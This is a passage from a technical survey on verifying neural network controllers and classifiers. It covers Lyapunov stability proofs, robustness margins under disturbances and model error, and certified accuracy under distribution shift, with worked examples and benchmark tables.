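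A continuous-time proof has to bound the product ∇V(x)·f(x), and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the slopes of common network units to α,β-CROWN. With these bounds, α,β-CROWN verified each of six two-variable systems in three to four seconds, whereas the SMT solver dReal took from two minutes to 11 hours. They also avoid rerunning the verifier for each choice of level. If the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region to exclude that state and continues. Its earlier proofs remain valid because the condition now has to hold at fewer states.

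The cart and pole took 21 hours to verify. For three systems with six variables, the only evidence common to all three is that a strong PGD search found no violations. For one of these, the quadrotor, the verifier proved after 58 hours that the loop never leaves a certain set, but it did not prove that the loop converges from there.

### Networks that are positive by design

The choice of network for V also affects the result. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared several designs that make V zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any weights. Two of them limit its shape further:

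- An input convex network h never curves downward. V is ReLU(h(x) − h(0)) plus a small multiple of the distance from the target or of its square.
- A Polyak–Łojasiewicz network has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that never shrinks a distance below μ times its original length or stretches it beyond ν times. It follows that ½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

The second design also controls the shape of the certified set. The largest ball around the target that fits inside a sublevel set has a radius at least μ/ν times that of the smallest ball containing the set, so a low ratio of ν to μ rules out long, thin sets. But too strict a limit on the ratio can exclude useful functions. In the running example, half the square of the V that certified |x| < 4.5 has this form with μ = 1 and ν = 6, so limiting the ratio to 4 would exclude it.

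Ledesma Martin and Pauli first trained each controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, then trained the Lyapunov function V for that controller, and finally trained the two together. A mixed-integer verifier checked the result, and any counterexamples it found were used in further training. Once a box of states passed, the program tried to verify successive rings around it without retraining.

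On the pendulum, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network gave an average certified area of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic V and 194 for an ordinary network. It also passed verification at the first attempt in all five runs, while the ordinary network needed about five attempts on average. The limits on slope probably contributed more to the improvement than positivity did, because making the ordinary network positive by design reduced its average area to 112.

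The advantage didn't fully carry over to the second system, a vehicle following a circular path. There the quadratic V reached an average of 56 after the rings were added, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network reached 24. The proofs also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, so they don't establish asymptotic stability.

### How far the proofs reach

The table gives the volume of the certified region and the time taken. The columns refer to the method of Yang and colleagues; CT-BaB; the better of the structured and quadratic functions tested by Ledesma Martin and Pauli; and the two-stage method. Volumes can be compared only within a row, because the variables have different units.

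| System | Variables in the proof | PGD counterexamples | CT-BaB | Structured or quadratic V | Two-stage, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239, 33 s | 505, 1.8 s | 821, 259 s with training | 2,947, 3.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 18.3, 39 s | 20.8, 3.0 s | 55.8, 73 s with training | 122, 3.8 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.3, 94 s | 12.2, 5.3 s | – | – |
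| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 1.35, 2.7 s | – | 306, 21 h |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | – | 47.0, 16 s | – | no proof |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.3, 1.1 h | 54.4, 49 s | – | no proof of convergence |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.8 h | – | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | – | no proof |

The largest complete proof among these covers eight variables, four of which are errors in the controller's estimate of the state. Even proofs for six variables, as in the aircraft, are recent. DITL, the earlier method, could no longer train a controller for the aircraft once its developers fixed the code that had checked too small a region, but CT-BaB could. LSNC-ReLU, the quadrotor benchmark that two verifiers solved completely in VNN-COMP 2026, also has six variables.

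Verification takes more computation in higher dimensions mainly because the verifier splits the state space into pieces, and the number of pieces grows steeply even though it splits only where the bounds are loose. In the CT-BaB experiments, α,β-CROWN examined about 18,000 pieces for the cart and pole, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar.

Training also gets harder with more variables, because random states almost always fall outside the region being certified. A region half as wide as its box in every direction fills a quarter of the box with two variables but only 1/256 of it with eight. CT-BaB's target for its larger systems was a certified region that fills a tenth of the box. The certified regions filled about 8% for the cart and pole, 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1% for the quadrotor with lidar.

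Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs of the quadrotor in three dimensions from inside the estimated region, and all of them converged. PGD still found violations of the Lyapunov condition after long retraining, so their trained V could not prove stability, although the loop may well be stable in that region.

Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting on the network's units as well as on the state might extend certified training to more variables. Splitting on units helped make large image classifiers verifiable. In control, though, even after fixing every ReLU unit as active or inactive, the verifier would still have to split the state to bound the sines and products in the plant's equations.

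## Keeping the stability proof under disturbances, sensor error and model error

The Lyapunov proofs described so far assume that the plant follows its equations exactly and that no outside disturbance acts on it. In the running example, the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 5 to |x| < 3.33 if the plant grows by 30% a step instead of 20%. For a growth factor a, the region is |x| < 1/(a − 1). An error of 8% in a therefore shrinks the region by a third, because the controller has to overcome the growth per step, a − 1, which rises by half from 0.2 to 0.3.

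### Input-to-state stability

Let w be a disturbance that can change at every step, so that x⁺ = g(x) + w. A loop that something keeps pushing cannot converge to a point, so the definition of stability has to change. A loop is input-to-state stable if

|x_t| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(δ),

where δ is the size of the largest disturbance. The term β is the remaining effect of the starting state and fades to zero over time. The term γ is the lasting effect of the disturbance. It grows with δ and is zero when δ is zero, in which case the definition reduces to asymptotic stability. The earlier result for sensor error has this form, with 0.5ᵗ|x₀| as β and 1.4ε as γ.

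For an unstable plant with limited control action, input-to-state stability can hold only for initial states within some region and disturbances below some size. For example, if w = 1 at every step, even the strongest permitted action only cancels the disturbance, so x⁺ is at least 1.2x and any positive state keeps growing.

### How much disturbance a certificate tolerates

An existing Lyapunov certificate already contains a margin, which follows from the theorem of Li and colleagues that covered sensor error. Suppose V falls by at least a fraction κ at every step from every state with V ≤ ρ, and has Lipschitz constant L. A push of size δ then raises V by at most Lδ, so V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + Lδ, and the set V ≤ ρ stays invariant as long as

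δ ≤ κρ/L.

In the running example, V = |x| has L = 1, and the decrease condition holds on |x| ≤ 4 with κ = 0.05. The formula gives 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Direct calculation gives the same result, because from x = 4 the loop moves to 3.8, and a push of 0.2 returns it to 4.

The same formula applies when the model has the wrong growth factor. The real plant x⁺ = 1.3x + u equals the model 1.2x + u plus a disturbance of 0.1x, which is at most 0.1ρ in magnitude on the set |x| ≤ ρ. For ρ of at least 1.43, the best κ is 1/ρ − 0.2, so the set tolerates a disturbance of up to 1 − 0.2ρ. This limit is at least 0.1ρ for ρ up to 3.33, which is exactly where the true region ends.

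| Certified set | Best κ | Largest disturbance tolerated | Largest growth factor tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 4.9 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 1.204 |
| \|x\| ≤ 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.43 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.7 |

A designer who trains for the largest certified region will therefore tend to get the smallest margin at its edge.

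The formula is exact here for pushes, but it can greatly overestimate how far from the target the state ends up. Under a disturbance of 0.1, it bounds the final V by Lδ/κ, which is 2 for κ = 0.05, while the real loop settles within 0.2 of the target. The bound is loose because 0.05 is the value of κ at the worst state in the set, and most states have a much larger one. Applying the argument in stages recovers the 0.2. Once the state is inside |x| ≤ 2.5, κ is 0.2 and the bound drops to 0.5. This puts the state inside |x| ≤ 1.43, where κ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.2.

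Treating sensor error as a disturbance is similarly conservative. An error of ε changes the action by at most 0.7ε, so this approach permits an ε of up to 0.29 on |x| ≤ 4. The set actually stays invariant for ε up to 2.86, about ten times as much, because the controller is well into saturation at x = 4 and a moderately wrong reading still produces a full push.

The formula also requires the whole set V ≤ ρ to lie inside the box that the verifier checked. For the earlier two-variable loop that multiplies the state by 0.9, Yang and colleagues can certify the entire square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. With V = x₁² + x₂², κ is 0.19, ρ is 2 and L is about 2.83, so κρ/L is 0.13. But a push of 0.13 can move the state (1, 0) to (1.03, 0), outside the square that the verifier checked. A certified set that reaches the edge of its box needs a separate check that disturbed states stay inside.

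### Robust control Lyapunov functions

Because one κ for a whole region gives away so much, it is better to put the disturbance into the condition that the verifier checks at each state. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this for plants that follow the differential equation

rate of change of x = f(x, u) + G·d.

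The disturbance d can vary with time and with the state, but its size never exceeds a known function ε(x). The matrix G determines which state variables it acts on. For a pendulum, for instance, an unexpected torque changes the speed directly but not the angle. The controller π and the function V have to satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)·G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω is a required rate of decrease. The first term is the usual rate of change of V. The second is the most that any permitted disturbance can add, which happens when it pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest.

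Close to the target, the disturbance can outweigh the controller, so the condition applies only at a distance of μ or more from the target. The proof then gives ultimate boundedness, which means that runs starting in the certified region enter a smaller set around the target and stay there. With no disturbance and μ = 0, the guarantee becomes ordinary asymptotic stability.

Both V and the controller are networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, built from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. In principle this barely restricts V, since multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change what it proves. It does restrict the controller, which needs some minimum sensitivity to stabilize an unstable plant, and Wei and colleagues suggest giving the controller a larger constant. In return, the structure gives formulas that bound the second and third derivatives of V.

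The verifier uses these formulas to bound a function over a small box from its behaviour at the centre. It has three ways to do so:

- It can take the value at the centre and subtract the most that the Lipschitz constant permits. The error shrinks in proportion to the width of the box.
- It can add the slope at the centre and bound only the curvature. The error shrinks with the square of the width.
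- It can add the curvature at the centre and bound only the third derivative. The error shrinks with the cube.

It keeps the tightest result and splits the box if that isn't good enough. In six dimensions, increasing the precision tenfold multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by a million with the first kind of bound and by a thousand with the second. The decrease condition itself isn't smooth because the controller's output is clipped, so Wei and colleagues derived a special version of the bound for it.

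They tested six systems, each with four training runs, and every run passed. The table gives the average time to verify the decrease condition when V has two layers.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 16 min, two of four runs timed out | 4.4 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s | numerical error |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 107 s, three of four runs timed out | numerical error |
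| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h | numerical error |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min | over 6 h | numerical error |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | internal error |

α,β-CROWN may have failed more because of how it handles this formula than because of any limit of bound propagation. The two-stage method described earlier verified several continuous-time loops using a version of α,β-CROWN with tighter bounds.

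On the pendulum, the certified region filled 72% of the state box, compared with 23% for a linear-quadratic regulator and 29% for the 2019 method of Chang's group. However, the disturbance was mild. It combined friction with an oscillating torque and reached at most 0.4 newton metres, compared with the motor's maximum of 15. The proof does not show that the Lyapunov function decreases within 0.3 of the target, although simulated runs settled within 0.05.

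The algorithm can stop and report success once it has shown that a condition holds to within a small tolerance. For the decrease condition, V still decreases outside the excluded ball if the tolerance is smaller than ω everywhere in that region.

Model error, the difference between the model and the real plant, can also be treated as d if the engineer has a proven limit on its size. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as strong as that limit, and they leave finding it to others. If only a few parameters are unknown and they enter the equations linearly, such as a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3, it is enough to check the extreme combinations of their values.

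### Replacing each unit with a sector

An older approach avoids splitting the state space. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each unit of the network with a simple region that contains its graph. A unit with input v and output w lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines w = αv and w = βv, or equivalently if

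(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

The smooth, S-shaped function tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] for all inputs and in the much narrower sector [0.76, 1] for inputs between −1 and 1. When a unit's equilibrium point is not at the origin, Yin and colleagues measure its input v and output w from that point.

For a linear plant, they take a quadratic V and look for non-negative weights λᵢ, one per unit, such that

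V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for every nonzero combination of state and unit outputs. The real network makes every term of the sum non-negative, so V must fall. Finding V and the weights is a semidefinite program. A second condition keeps the certified set, an ellipsoid, within the range of inputs for which the sectors hold.

With the clipped controller, the clipping can be treated as a single unit with input v = 0.7x. For |x| ≤ 4, |v| is at most 2.8, where the output has magnitude 1, so the unit lies in the sector [1/2.8, 1], or about [0.357, 1]. Each step then multiplies the state by a factor between 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.95. The upper factor is the true worst case, reached at |x| = 4, and the same method can certify any region |x| ≤ r with r < 5. A sector covering all inputs would be [0, 1], which includes a controller that always outputs zero, so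 the proof would fail.

The same controller can be written with two ReLU units as u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1). Over |x| ≤ 4, and measured from the equilibrium, the first unit responds with a slope between 0.36 and 1 and the second with a slope between 0 and 0.64. The sectors allow the first unit to take its smallest slope while the second takes its largest. The action would then be +0.2x, which pushes the state away from the equilibrium, and the next state would be 1.4x. These slopes cannot occur together, because the first unit reaches its smallest slope only at x = −4 and the second reaches its largest only at x = 4. But the semidefinite program must still account for the combination, so the certified region shrinks from |x| < 5 to |x| < 2.22, although the function hasn't changed.

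Model error goes into the program in the same way. A growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3 can be written as x⁺ = 1.2x + u + q with q² ≤ (0.1x)². The bound on q adds one more inequality with its own weight. If the clipping is treated as a single unit, the proof then covers |x| < 3.33, as before. For effects with memory, such as a time delay, Yin and colleagues use integral quadratic constraints, which bound a sum over the whole run instead of bounding each step. A delay, for example, never increases a signal's total energy. They illustrated the method on a nonlinear pendulum and on a vehicle whose steering actuator is uncertain.

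Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that programs of this kind become computationally demanding for networks with many units, are prone to numerical trouble, and generally certify conservative regions. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses a version that compares any two inputs to a unit. This version can be used to design controllers as well as check them, but it is also somewhat conservative.

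### Exact descriptions of the units

The two-unit example fails because a sector permits a whole range of outputs for each input. Detailleur and colleagues work with a method that describes a ReLU unit exactly, through three polynomial conditions on its input z and output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition means that y is either 0 or z, and the first two select the larger. Each input now has only one possible output, so the impossible combination disappears and V = x² satisfies the decrease condition on any set that stops short of |x| = 5. A sum-of-squares program still has to find a proof of this, and the plant's equations must be polynomial.

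Functions such as tanh satisfy no polynomial equation, so the method can only bound them. Detailleur and colleagues therefore designed two new activation functions that behave much like tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) but have exact polynomial descriptions. An engineer who plans to use this kind of proof can train the controller with these functions from the start. Detailleur and colleagues also widened the set of candidate functions V and made the program enlarge the certified region directly.

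### Controllers that are stable by construction

Detailleur and colleagues also showed that the method covers recurrent equilibrium networks. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. In a recurrent equilibrium network, the units can also feed into one another within a step, so their outputs are the solution of an equation. The class includes ordinary recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks, which are commonly used to process sequences. It is useful for control because designers can write the weights as formulas of freely trained parameters that make the network stable for every value of those parameters. Ordinary gradient descent then keeps the network stable throughout training.

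A stable controller doesn't make a stable loop, however, as u = 0 showed. The network has to enter the loop in a way that uses the plant's equations. One way, known as the Youla parameterisation, starts from a simple controller that already works and adds a network that receives only the model's prediction error. Leaving the limit on u aside, let

u = −0.7x + q,

where q is the output of a stable network whose input is the difference between the measured state and the state that the model predicted one step earlier. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the prediction error is zero and q fades away. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x + q then converges whatever the network's weights are, so training can concentrate on how the loop reacts to disturbances.

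A wrong model closes a second loop through the network. If the plant really grows by 30%, the prediction error is 0.1 times the previous state. A network that simply multiplies its input by 5 would give

x⁺ = 0.6x + 0.5 × (previous x),

which grows by about 7% a step. Convergence is certain only if the network never amplifies its input by a factor of 4 or more. A designer who expects model error therefore has to limit the network's gain as well as its stability.

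Other researchers build stability into a learned model of the plant. Harting and colleagues train an arbitrary network for the plant's rate of change together with a function V, and then correct the network's output along the gradient of V so that V falls at a prescribed rate. Their V satisfies a version of Zubov's equation, so it gives the model's exact region of attraction. Earlier designs forced the model to converge from every starting state, which misrepresents any plant that converges only from some of them. Both approaches guarantee stability only for the model, so extending the guarantee to the plant again requires a bound on the model's error.

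### Plants known only from data

Such a limit can come from measurements. Suppose an engineer knows that x⁺ = ax + u but not the value of a, and can measure the next state to within 0.01. A measurement from x = 0.1 determines a to within 0.1. If the estimate is 1.2, a could be as high as 1.3, and the engineer can certify only |x| < 3.33. A measurement from x = 1 determines a to within 0.01 and extends the region to |x| < 4.76.

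Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, turn this idea into a method for training a controller and a Lyapunov function for an unknown plant. They make four assumptions:

- The plant's rate of change is A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and only the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the speed, the sine of the angle and the torque. It may contain functions that turn out to be irrelevant, but it must not lack one that matters.
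- The samples are varied enough to separate the effects of the listed functions.
- The measured rates of change contain errors with a known limit on their total size, while the measured states and actions are exact.
- Nothing disturbs the plant once the controller is running.

Many matrices A are then consistent with the data, and the proof has to cover them all. Let Â be the estimate, Δ the limit on the errors and M a matrix computed from the samples. Hu and colleagues require, for some positive number α,

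2∇V·ÂZ + α‖∇V·Δ‖² + (1/α)‖MZ‖² < 0

at every state except the target. The first term is twice the rate of change of V under the estimated model. The other two together are at least as large as anything the errors in Â could add, because 2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α for any numbers a and b. If the inequality holds and V is positive away from the target, the controller stabilises every plant consistent with the data, including the real one. Training adjusts α along with the two networks.

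For a pendulum, Hu and colleagues used 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate. The solver dReal confirmed the conditions for angles of up to 3.14 radians and speeds of up to 2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the upright position. More samples made the proof harder because the limit on the total error grows with every sample. They report that they could certify stability with up to 1,000 samples.

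Inside the ball, they use a local proof like that of Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, which needs a bound on the curvature of the equations. They use the largest curvature found at densely sampled states as that bound. This step isn't a proof, because the samples can miss the maximum. In the pendulum example, the local argument holds out to a radius of 0.21 and only has to hold out to 0.05, so it would fail only if the samples understated the curvature more than fourfold. In a second example, a magnet that levitates an iron ball, it holds out to 0.062 and has to hold out to 0.04, so an understatement of more than about 50% would make it fail. A computed bound on the curvature, like the one Wei and colleagues derive for their networks, would make this step a proof.

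## Guaranteed accuracy when the data distribution shifts

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases in training or testing and the distribution in use. It can change a network's accuracy. For example, a network that classifies 95% of test images correctly can have a different accuracy on another mixture of images. However, a proof that covers every disturbance up to a given size holds no matter how often each disturbance occurs.

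Let x be an input and y its correct label. For a network that reads road signs, the distribution of x and y can shift in three ways:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change, but any given input still has the same correct label. For example, snow covers part of each sign.
- In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but signs with a given label look the same as before. A car that leaves the motorway for the city sees more stop signs.
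- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. The car crosses a border, and a familiar sign means something else.

No guarantee based on old labels can hold under unlimited concept shift, because every label could change. Most of the methods below deal with changes to the inputs.

### What a certified test set leaves out

One of the CIFAR-10 networks from certified training had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, which is the share of test images it provably classifies correctly when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. Each proof covers only images within that distance of one test image. A new photograph of a cat will almost certainly be farther than that from every test image, so none of the proofs applies to it.

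The 66% figure applies to new photographs only by statistical inference. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample, the share of new images from the same source that the network classifies correctly and stably should be within about one percentage point of 66%. Photographs taken in fog come from a different source, so the inference doesn't cover them, and the share could still be 66% or could fall to zero.

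The certificates become useful again if something limits the shift. Suppose a network has certified accuracy c at radius R, and the shift moves inputs by r on average without changing their labels. At most a share r/R of the inputs can move farther than R, since otherwise the average would exceed r. Accuracy after the shift is therefore at least

c − r/R.

The LipNeXt network described earlier had a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. If a shift moves images by 3.6/255 on average, the network still classifies at least 71.7% correctly, apart from sampling error.

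### Measuring a shift

An ambiguity set is the set of distributions over which an engineer claims a guarantee. A common choice is every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the original. Each way of pairing cases from the old distribution with cases from the new one gives an average distance between paired cases, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average that any pairing can achieve. If a machine used to start at 0 or 1 equally often and now starts at 0.1 or 1 equally often, the distance is 0.05.

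Some measures of distribution shift compare how probable each case is under the two distributions. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that these measures become infinite or reach their maximum when the distributions have no cases in common, however similar the cases are. The Wasserstein distance stays small if each new case is close to an old one.

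The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, it differs between two partners by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the best pairing gives

average loss after the shift ≤ average loss before + L·r,

where r is the Wasserstein distance. With L = 2 and r = 0.05, the average loss rises by at most 0.1.

The running example has such a loss, the distance from the target summed over a whole run. With the clipped controller, the state halves at every step from any start x with |x| ≤ 1.43, so the total is 2|x| and L = 2. If every start moves outward by 0.05 within this range, the average total rises by exactly 0.1.

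A Wasserstein distance of 0.05 also allows one start in a hundred to move by 5 while the rest don't move. The total is infinite for a run that starts at 5. The certificate doesn't cover this case because L = 2 holds only up to 1.43. An engineer who uses this certificate must also show that no start moves beyond 1.43.

Accuracy has no finite Lipschitz constant because a tiny change in an input can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Smooth losses have one, but Kumar and colleagues note that it becomes extremely large for deep networks.

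### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the global Lipschitz constant. They imagine an adversary who may move each example z₀ anywhere but pays a price γ for the squared distance. The most the adversary can gain is

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² ],

where ℓ is the loss. By this definition, ℓ(z) is at most φ(z₀) + γ‖z − z₀‖² for every z. If a shift has an average squared distance of at most ρ, averaging over the pairs gives

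average loss after the shift ≤ γρ + average of φ before the shift.

The right side depends only on the old distribution, and the bound holds for any penalty multiplier. By a duality theorem, the multiplier that minimizes the right side makes it equal to the true worst case.

Suppose the loss is x², the average of x² is 1, and ρ = 0.01. For γ above 1, the adversary's best move is from x₀ to γx₀/(γ − 1), which gives φ(x₀) = γx₀²/(γ − 1). The bound is then 0.01γ + γ/(γ − 1). Its minimum is 1.21, at γ = 11. The adversary reaches exactly this loss by moving every state 10% farther from zero.

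If γ were below 1, φ would be infinite, because the loss would grow faster than the penalty for moving. Above 1, the adversary maximises an upside-down parabola, so gradient ascent always finds the maximum. Gradient ascent also finds the maximum for any other loss whose slope changes gradually, if γ is large enough. A large γ corresponds to a small shift, so the method is tractable only for small shifts. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at every bend, which removes this guarantee, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth units instead.

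The method is adversarial training with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the penalised loss. Unlike PGD, it sets no fixed limit on how far each input can move, so the adversary can move some examples far and leave others unchanged. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

To cover the distribution the training data came from, the certificate needs an extra error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots. Without it, the bound applies only to shifts of the sample itself.

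They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All the networks they compared had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Theirs was the most robust to small PGD attacks, but it did worse than ordinary adversarial training against large attacks. The certificate stayed above the worst loss they could find on test data. However, the penalised loss was guaranteed to have a single peak for only 98% of the training images. On the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the maximum, so the computed bound could be slightly too low.

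### Faster estimates and overfitting

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, replaced the search for the worst shift with an estimate based on the slope of the loss. If δ is the root-mean-square distance that inputs move, then for small δ

worst average loss ≈ average loss before + δ × (root-mean-square slope of the loss).

In the example with x², the root-mean-square slope is 2 and δ is 0.1, so the estimate is 1.2, while the true worst case is 1.21. Bai and colleagues call the accuracy bounds they derive this way certified, but the bounds are accurate only to first order, so the true accuracy can fall outside them.

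They also used the estimate to build attacks. PGD is the special case in which every image has the same perturbation limit, δ. An attacker limited only in the average perturbation is at least as strong, because any attack that keeps each image's perturbation within δ also keeps the average within δ. This attacker can make little or no change to images that the network already misclassifies or would misclassify after a small change, and make larger changes to images farther from the decision boundary.

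Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization also suffers from robust overfitting, where robustness on test data gets worse after a certain point in training. They attribute this to the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from, which a Wasserstein ball around the sample doesn't account for.

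They therefore enlarge the ambiguity set in two steps. The adversary first moves the sample by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, then changes the probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to γ. (This γ is a budget, not the price in the method of Sinha and colleagues.) They prove that the true distribution lies in this set with probability at least

1 − e^(−γn)·(4/δ)^m,

where n is the sample size, δ is a small length that depends on ε, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. When the true distribution lies in the set, the worst loss over the set is an upper bound on the true average loss.

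The usefulness of this guarantee depends heavily on m, the number of balls. If the input is a single state between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.3, then δ is 0.1 and ten balls are enough. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, γ then needs to be only about 0.0044. A distribution shift of that size raises the average of a loss between 0 and 1 by less than 0.05.

Images are much harder to cover. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of balls stays manageable because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, citing estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 13-dimensional cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.1 takes more than ten trillion balls, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The budget γ would have to be so large that the adversary could put nearly all the probability on the worst possible input. The evidence for the method on images therefore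 comes from experiments, in which Liu and colleagues report much less robust overfitting for little extra computation.

### Randomising within a family of transformations

Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy directly, without a Lipschitz constant for the network. Like randomised smoothing, their method adds noise to the input, but the noise can act on a property such as colour instead of on each pixel. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by 2^θ₁, 2^θ₂ and 2^θ₃, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two versions of an image is the length of the shortest vector θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) that turns one into the other.

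The network classifies one randomly recoloured copy of each image. Let ψ(d) bound how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the random copies of two images at distance d. If a shift has Wasserstein distance ε, then

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before − ψ(ε).

The proof pairs images from the original distribution with images from the shifted one. Within each pair, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ of the distance between the two images. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over the pairs is at most ψ of the average distance.

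This requires transformations that combine by addition, so that recolouring by θ and then by θ′ equals recolouring by θ + θ′. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues use noise uniformly distributed between 0 and a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a up to a maximum of 1. The table uses noise levels from their experiments, σ = 10 and a = 12. The two columns measure distance differently, so the shifts in a given row are not equally visible.

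| Size of shift ε | Most accuracy lost, colour | Most accuracy lost, brightness and saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 2 | 8.0 points | 16.7 points |
| 5 | 19.7 points | 41.7 points |
| 10 | 38.3 points | 83.3 points |

Doubling the red values in every image is a colour shift of at most 1. These losses are measured from the accuracy of the randomised network, which the noise may already have lowered.

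With σ = 10, the noise typically makes one colour channel hundreds or thousands of times as strong as the others, so most random copies show little more than one channel. Kumar and colleagues also tried picking one channel at random, rescaling it and discarding the other two. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the random copies are the same before and after the shift. This gave a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. For hue rotations, applying a uniformly random rotation gave 87.9%, again for shifts of any size.

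Kumar and colleagues needed about 25 seconds and 100,000 samples to certify a network at 99.9% confidence. Ordinary randomised smoothing takes roughly as much computation to certify one image, but their certificate covers only the network's average accuracy and does not guarantee any individual answer.

The guarantee covers only transformations in the chosen family. If no colour shift turns one image into another, the distance between them is infinite, even if they differ in only one pixel. Strictly speaking, this excludes a real recoloured photograph, because a camera rounds colour values and the rounded values no longer fit the formula exactly. Kumar and colleagues leave more complicated changes, such as weather, to future work.

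### Learning the perturbation set from examples

Nobody can write a short formula for snow on a road sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore train a generator G on pairs of original and altered images. The generator takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version of x. The perturbation set is

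S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·s(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where the networks μ and s set the centre and scale of the alterations for each image. To check that a classifier gives the right label everywhere in S(x), the verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network whose input is z.

This creates a difficulty because image generators usually end in S-shaped units such as the sigmoid. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for verifying generators assumed networks made of linear pieces, which rules out the best generators. Wu and colleagues enclose each S-shaped curve between straight lines and look for a counterexample. If the counterexample exists only because the lines fit the curve too loosely, they tighten the lines around that point and try again.

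VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind, in which a generator slants handwritten digits. Ladner and colleagues report that six programs solved all 72 problems in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem, found all 8 counterexamples and 53 of the proofs. For small digit classifiers, then, verifying the two networks together is no longer the obstacle.

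The proof still assumes that the generator produces the images the classifier will receive. Wu and colleagues rely on earlier theorems showing that a well-trained generator approximates the true shift, meaning that, with high probability, some small z produces an image within a small distance β of the real altered image. But the real image may lie just outside S(x), where the classifier could fail. To cover such images, the verifier would also have to allow every generated image to change by up to β, and the engineer would need a trustworthy value for β.

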